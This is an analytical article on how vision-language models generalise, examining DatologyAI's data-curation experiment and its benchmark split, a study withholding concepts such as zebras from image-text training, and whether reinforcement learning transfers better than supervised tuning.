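For *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI trained pairs of models on 25 billion tokens each, changing only the data within a pair. Each model joins an existing image encoder, SigLIP2, to a Qwen3 language model and has about 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters.

DatologyAI trained the baseline model on about 10 million samples from MAmmoTH-VL, a pooled instruction collection that covers captioning, locating objects, and questions about photographs, documents, charts and maths. It made the curated model's training set from the same samples by removing duplicates and poor examples, changing the proportions of the mixture, and adding synthetic examples, some aimed at particular skills. Before training either model, it removed documents that matched test items.

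DatologyAI sells data curation and advertises gains of up to about 13 percentage points for the same training cost, so it has an interest in the result. It describes the pipeline only in outline and doesn't name the skills it generated data for. It made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *DataComp-VLM*, compared such changes using 160 datasets and found that the mixture's proportions mattered more than filtering.

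### What the benchmark split withholds

DatologyAI divided 20 public benchmarks into 11 "targeted" ones, whose formats influenced the synthetic data or the mixture, and nine "untargeted" ones, which influenced neither. Some of the untargeted benchmarks still test skills similar to those in the targeted group. The table gives the untargeted scores for the models with 2 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

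| Untargeted benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | Curated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | multiple-choice questions on many abilities | 69.7 | 70.3 | 0.6 |
| OCRBench | reading text | 66.9 | 70.6 | 3.7 |
| DetailCaps | captioning | 63.1 | 63.5 | 0.4 |
| CAPability | captioning | 60.9 | 61.7 | 0.8 |
| CVBench-2D | spatial reasoning | 47.2 | 65.2 | 18.0 |
| CVBench-3D | spatial reasoning | 55.8 | 76.3 | 20.5 |
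| 3DSRBench | spatial reasoning | 32.9 | 45.9 | 13.0 |
| Brand ID | naming a product's brand | 31.5 | 36.7 | 5.2 |
| BLINK | visual perception, often across several pictures | 41.7 | 44.8 | 3.1 |

DatologyAI kept some benchmarks out of its design decisions, which is a weaker test than withholding a task because both models still trained on captions, text in images and questions about photographs. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, kept whole categories of dataset out of InstructBLIP's training. Comparing targeted with untargeted benchmarks can show whether DatologyAI's curation helps only on the tests it was designed around, but most of the untargeted benchmarks are new datasets for familiar tasks.

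According to *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), MMBench's perception questions, like those of several similar benchmarks, come mainly from existing question-answering datasets or from image descriptions such as COCO's captions. A model trained on a large instruction collection has therefore practised very similar questions. The 0.6-point gain on MMBench is also smaller than the baseline's standard deviation across training runs (1.2 points), so it provides almost no evidence of transfer.

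### Where the gains came from

The average on the 11 targeted benchmarks rose 15.4 points, from 55.1 to 70.5. Four of these are grounding tests, in which the model must point to an object or draw a box around it. Without those four, the gain was 4.8 points. The average on the nine untargeted benchmarks rose 7.2 points, from 52.2 to 59.4.

The three spatial tests account for almost four fifths of the untargeted gain, and the other six benchmarks improved by only 2.3 points on average. Extra practice at locating objects may have helped with the spatial questions. Shorter answers can't explain their improvement, because both models already answered those questions with a single token.

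Much of the grounding gain came from drawing more accurate boxes, since the baseline could often find the object but not outline it accurately. On RefCOCO and two related sets, the baseline put the centre of its box inside the right region 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the curated model. A stricter test requires the area shared with the correct box to be at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes cover. Only 15% of the baseline's boxes passed this test, compared with 70% of the curated model's.

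DatologyAI also repeated the experiment with longer context lengths, meaning that the model processed more tokens at once in training. It reports that the average gain over all 20 benchmarks held steady, at 11.7, 10.3 and 11.9 points. Splitting up the same scores gives a different picture:

| Context length (tokens) | Gain on 4 grounding tests | Gain on 7 other targeted tests | Gain on 9 untargeted tests |
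|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 8,192 | 36.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 16,384 | 47.1 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

The baseline got much worse at drawing boxes, so the grounding gain grew and offset smaller gains elsewhere. Scores on the untargeted benchmarks still improved at every length, but the size of the improvement depends on a setting unrelated to the data.

The curated model also did better outside the benchmarks. AI agents gave the models about 1,100 open-ended prompts. On 67 questions about things such as car makes and bird species, the curated model gave the better answer 44 times and never the worse one. These results are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because the agents chose the pictures and prompts, and DatologyAI presents the results as selected wins.

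### From one image to several

Every training sample contained a single image, so a question about several images is a new format. BLINK's 14 tasks include many such questions. The curated model scored 44.8%, 3.1 points above the baseline, and each of its three training runs beat all three baseline runs. Both scores are still much closer to random guessing (38.1%) than to human performance (95.7%).

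The largest gain was on relative depth, from 59.1% to 77.4%. DatologyAI lists this among the tasks that need more than one image, but Fu and colleagues describe it as judging which of two marked points in a single photograph is closer to the camera. So although the gain is real, it isn't transfer to a new format.

Visual correspondence, which had the second-largest gain, does require two images. The model is given a point marked in one image and must find the same point in another, taken from a different angle or in different light. The baseline scored 27.1%, about the same as guessing among four options, and the curated model scored 39.0%. If all 14 tasks count equally, relative depth accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gain on BLINK, and visual correspondence for 0.8. The remaining 12 tasks improved by about 1.1 points on average.

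The format may also be less new to these models than it seems. They cut each large picture into as many as 12 tiles and add a small version of the whole, so the language model had often received features from a series of pictures, though all from the same image. The BLINK gain was smaller for the other model sizes (2.2 points with 1 billion parameters and 1.6 with 4 billion) and at the longer context lengths (1.6 and 1.2 points).

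### The comparison with Qwen3-VL and InternVL

DatologyAI also compares its curated 2-billion-parameter model with released models of similar size. It reports a lead of 9.9 points over InternVL3.5-2B and a gap of only 1.8 points to Qwen3-VL-2B, both of which used far more compute. The two groups of benchmarks give very different results:

| Model | 11 targeted | 9 untargeted | All 20 | Training compute |
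|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.1 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 1× |
| Curated | 70.5 | 59.4 | 65.5 | 1× |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5 | 60.7 | 55.6 | 17× |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 70.5 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 87× |

The curated model ties with Qwen3-VL-2B on the targeted benchmarks and trails it by 3.9 points on the untargeted ones. InternVL3.5-2B is slightly ahead of the curated model on the untargeted benchmarks, so the curated model's 9.9-point lead over it comes entirely from the targeted ones. Some of that lead may be due to answer format. On RefCOCO, InternVL3.5-2B scored 22% with replies averaging 151 tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 78% with replies of 23 tokens. The smaller model probably did not always give a bounding box in the expected format.

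These comparisons are much less controlled than the one with the baseline. The released models differ in their data, settings and training stages, and they went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning afterwards. DatologyAI tested one copy of each model, using the answer-generation settings of that model's developers. The compute figures exclude the language models' earlier text training and the production of DatologyAI's synthetic data.

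### Removing an object from the image-text data

Unlike DatologyAI, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues withheld objects from their models in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026). They modelled their test on Molyneux's problem, the philosophical question of whether a blind person who gained sight could recognise by eye what they had previously only felt. A vision encoder that can tell zebras from other animals is joined to a language model that can explain what a zebra is. The question is whether the combined model can name a zebra if its paired training data never included one.

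Gideoni and colleagues tested this in three settings. In two small ones, with 210 million parameters in total, they joined an image classifier to GPT-2 and trained only the connections between them on COCO. One system wrote captions, and the other picked the text that best matched a picture. In the large setting, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 but replaced its usual encoder, CLIP, with one that had learned only to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes.

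They withheld zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes in the small settings. For LLaVA they added ten more concepts, including violins and volcanoes, and trained three models, each without five of the 15 concepts. They removed a training pair if its text contained a withheld concept's name or if CLIP scored its image as similar enough to "a photo of a [name]". This removed at most 9% of the data.

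They also checked that both parts had learned the concepts. The concepts are all ImageNet classes, which the image classifiers recognise with high accuracy. After training, LLaVA's language model could still answer questions such as "What is a zebra?"

The test used about 100 ImageNet photographs per concept. Answers from the models that write text counted as correct if they contained the object's name. The matching system had to pick the right text out of 1,000. The table gives the average accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

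| Setting | Concepts withheld | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, 210 million parameters | 3.8% (0.2–9.2) | 81.0% (47.3–99.4) |
| Captioning, 210 million | 1.2% (0.0–3.0) | 84.0% (57.9–98.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 21.5% (11.9–32.8) | 87.3% (80.0–94.1) |

The small models almost never named a withheld object, and more complex adapters didn't help. The captioning system's best result was 2.2%. LLaVA did better but still missed about four out of five. Its mistakes suggest that it received some of the visual information, since it described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust and a zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe". Scoring by name gives no credit for either description, so it understates what the model perceived.

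### Why the connection might fail

Gideoni and colleagues argue that image encoders and language models organise concepts differently. Let v(zebra) be the average vector that the encoder produces for pictures of zebras, and w(zebra) the language model's vector for the word. Suppose that

v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes)

A linear adapter T that has learned to translate horses and stripes correctly will then turn a zebra picture into

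T(v(zebra)) = T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

If the word vectors have the same relationship, this equals w(zebra), and the model recognises zebras without having trained on them. Otherwise, the adapter maps the picture to the wrong vector. More generally, a linear map can translate every concept correctly only if every such relationship among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors.

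The test covered 15,455 analogies of the type "king is to queen as man is to woman", with pictures collected for 746 words. Text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. However, the words include countries, cities and adjectives such as "unreasonable", which are hard to photograph, so the result is weaker evidence about things that are easy to photograph, such as zebras and pizzas.

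A second measure compares the similarity scores that two models give to the same pairs of items. By this measure, an image encoder and a text encoder were 3.3 times as far apart as two text encoders. But DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, which both encode images, were 10.9 times as far apart, so the measure also reflects differences unrelated to whether a model encodes images or text.

The mathematical condition doesn't settle the question either, because if none of the image vectors is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map fits every pair exactly, possibly just by memorising them. Whether an adapter handles a withheld concept depends on which map it learns from the remaining data. The failure to name zebras is therefore better established than the explanation for it. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that better alignment would fix such failures. They did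 find a correlation across 37 versions of LLaVA that they trained with different encoders. Versions whose encoders were better aligned with the language model tended to do better on four tests known for simple failures.

### What limits the result

Leaked training examples of the withheld objects may have inflated LLaVA's 21.5%. At first the filter removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and about 20 remaining image-text pairs were enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often. It also recognised pizzas far more often than any other withheld object, which could be due to another leak. A stricter image filter roughly halved the accuracy, though it may also have removed useful pictures of similar things. Guessing from context doesn't seem to explain the score, because the models still got 19.6% when asked to name only the main object.

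LLaVA is larger than the small models and was trained on more varied data, so either difference could also explain its advantage. The experiment can't show how well an even larger model would do.

Most vision-language models use encoders such as CLIP or SigLIP2, which have already learned to connect pictures with words. Gideoni and colleagues include for comparison a LLaVA model with CLIP, which scored 95.3%, but the concepts were not withheld from its training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a concept is missing from all the paired image-text data, which is rare for zebras but plausible for an obscure tool or a new product.

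*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 released models on 560 concepts and found that later models don't necessarily recognise more of them. This suggests that the problem persists in newer models, although a test of released models can't show which concepts were missing from their training.

### A new format and a new concept

Together, the experiments suggest that a model can transfer to a new format more easily than to a new concept. DatologyAI's model could reuse abilities it had practised on single pictures to match a point across two pictures, whereas naming a zebra required a connection between a picture and a word that LLaVA had not learned in training.

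The two results aren't directly comparable. DatologyAI counted any improvement over a baseline as success, and its model still scored only 6.7 points above guessing on BLINK. Gideoni and colleagues set a much higher standard by comparing their models with copies that had seen the concepts. DatologyAI trained no copy on samples with several images, so nobody knows how much of the possible improvement its model achieved. The encoders also differ, since only DatologyAI's had learned from text as well as pictures. A fair comparison would withhold both a format and a set of concepts from the same model.

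The two kinds of novelty can also overlap. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much better at matching shapes, faces and parts of objects when these have names. A task in a familiar format can therefore be hard because the model has no word for what it needs to compare.

### Would reinforcement learning transfer better?

Earlier studies found that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute much of this advantage to the examples each method learns from. The reinforcement learning method they tested, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times, in this case eight, and gives each answer a weight:

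weight = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. GRPO therefore skips the hardest examples, which supervised tuning includes.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then tested it on artistic pictures (ImageNet-R) and unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A). Separately, they trained it to locate objects in RefCOCO and tested it on two other grounding datasets.

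| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of the two other grounding sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.0 |
| Supervised | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 70.9 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.4 |
| Supervised, without the hardest examples | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 72.0 |

Across the four shifted tests, GRPO averaged 59.5 and ordinary supervised tuning 57.6. Supervised tuning without the hardest examples averaged 61.1. (The paper prints 62.1, which doesn't match its individual scores.) So the choice of examples can matter more than the training method. All three methods made the model worse at artistic pictures than it was before training.

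These tests change the style of the pictures or the wording of the requests, but not the kind of task, so they don't show that either method helps with withheld tasks or concepts. GRPO would be unlikely to teach a model the name of an object it never names. If none of the model's eight answers to a zebra picture contains "zebra", all the rewards are zero, and so is the weight given to each answer in training.

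Reinforcement learning on a single kind of task can also harm performance on others. When Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on one category at a time, scores on captioning and instruction following fell by 6.9 to 13.9 points when the model was trained on a different category. Some categories helped others. Training on spatial tasks, for example, raised science and maths scores by 6.6 points. Mixing all the categories removed the harm. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for both training methods. Models trained on games under one rule did well under that rule but got worse under a different one, and transfer to other games improved when training included both rules.
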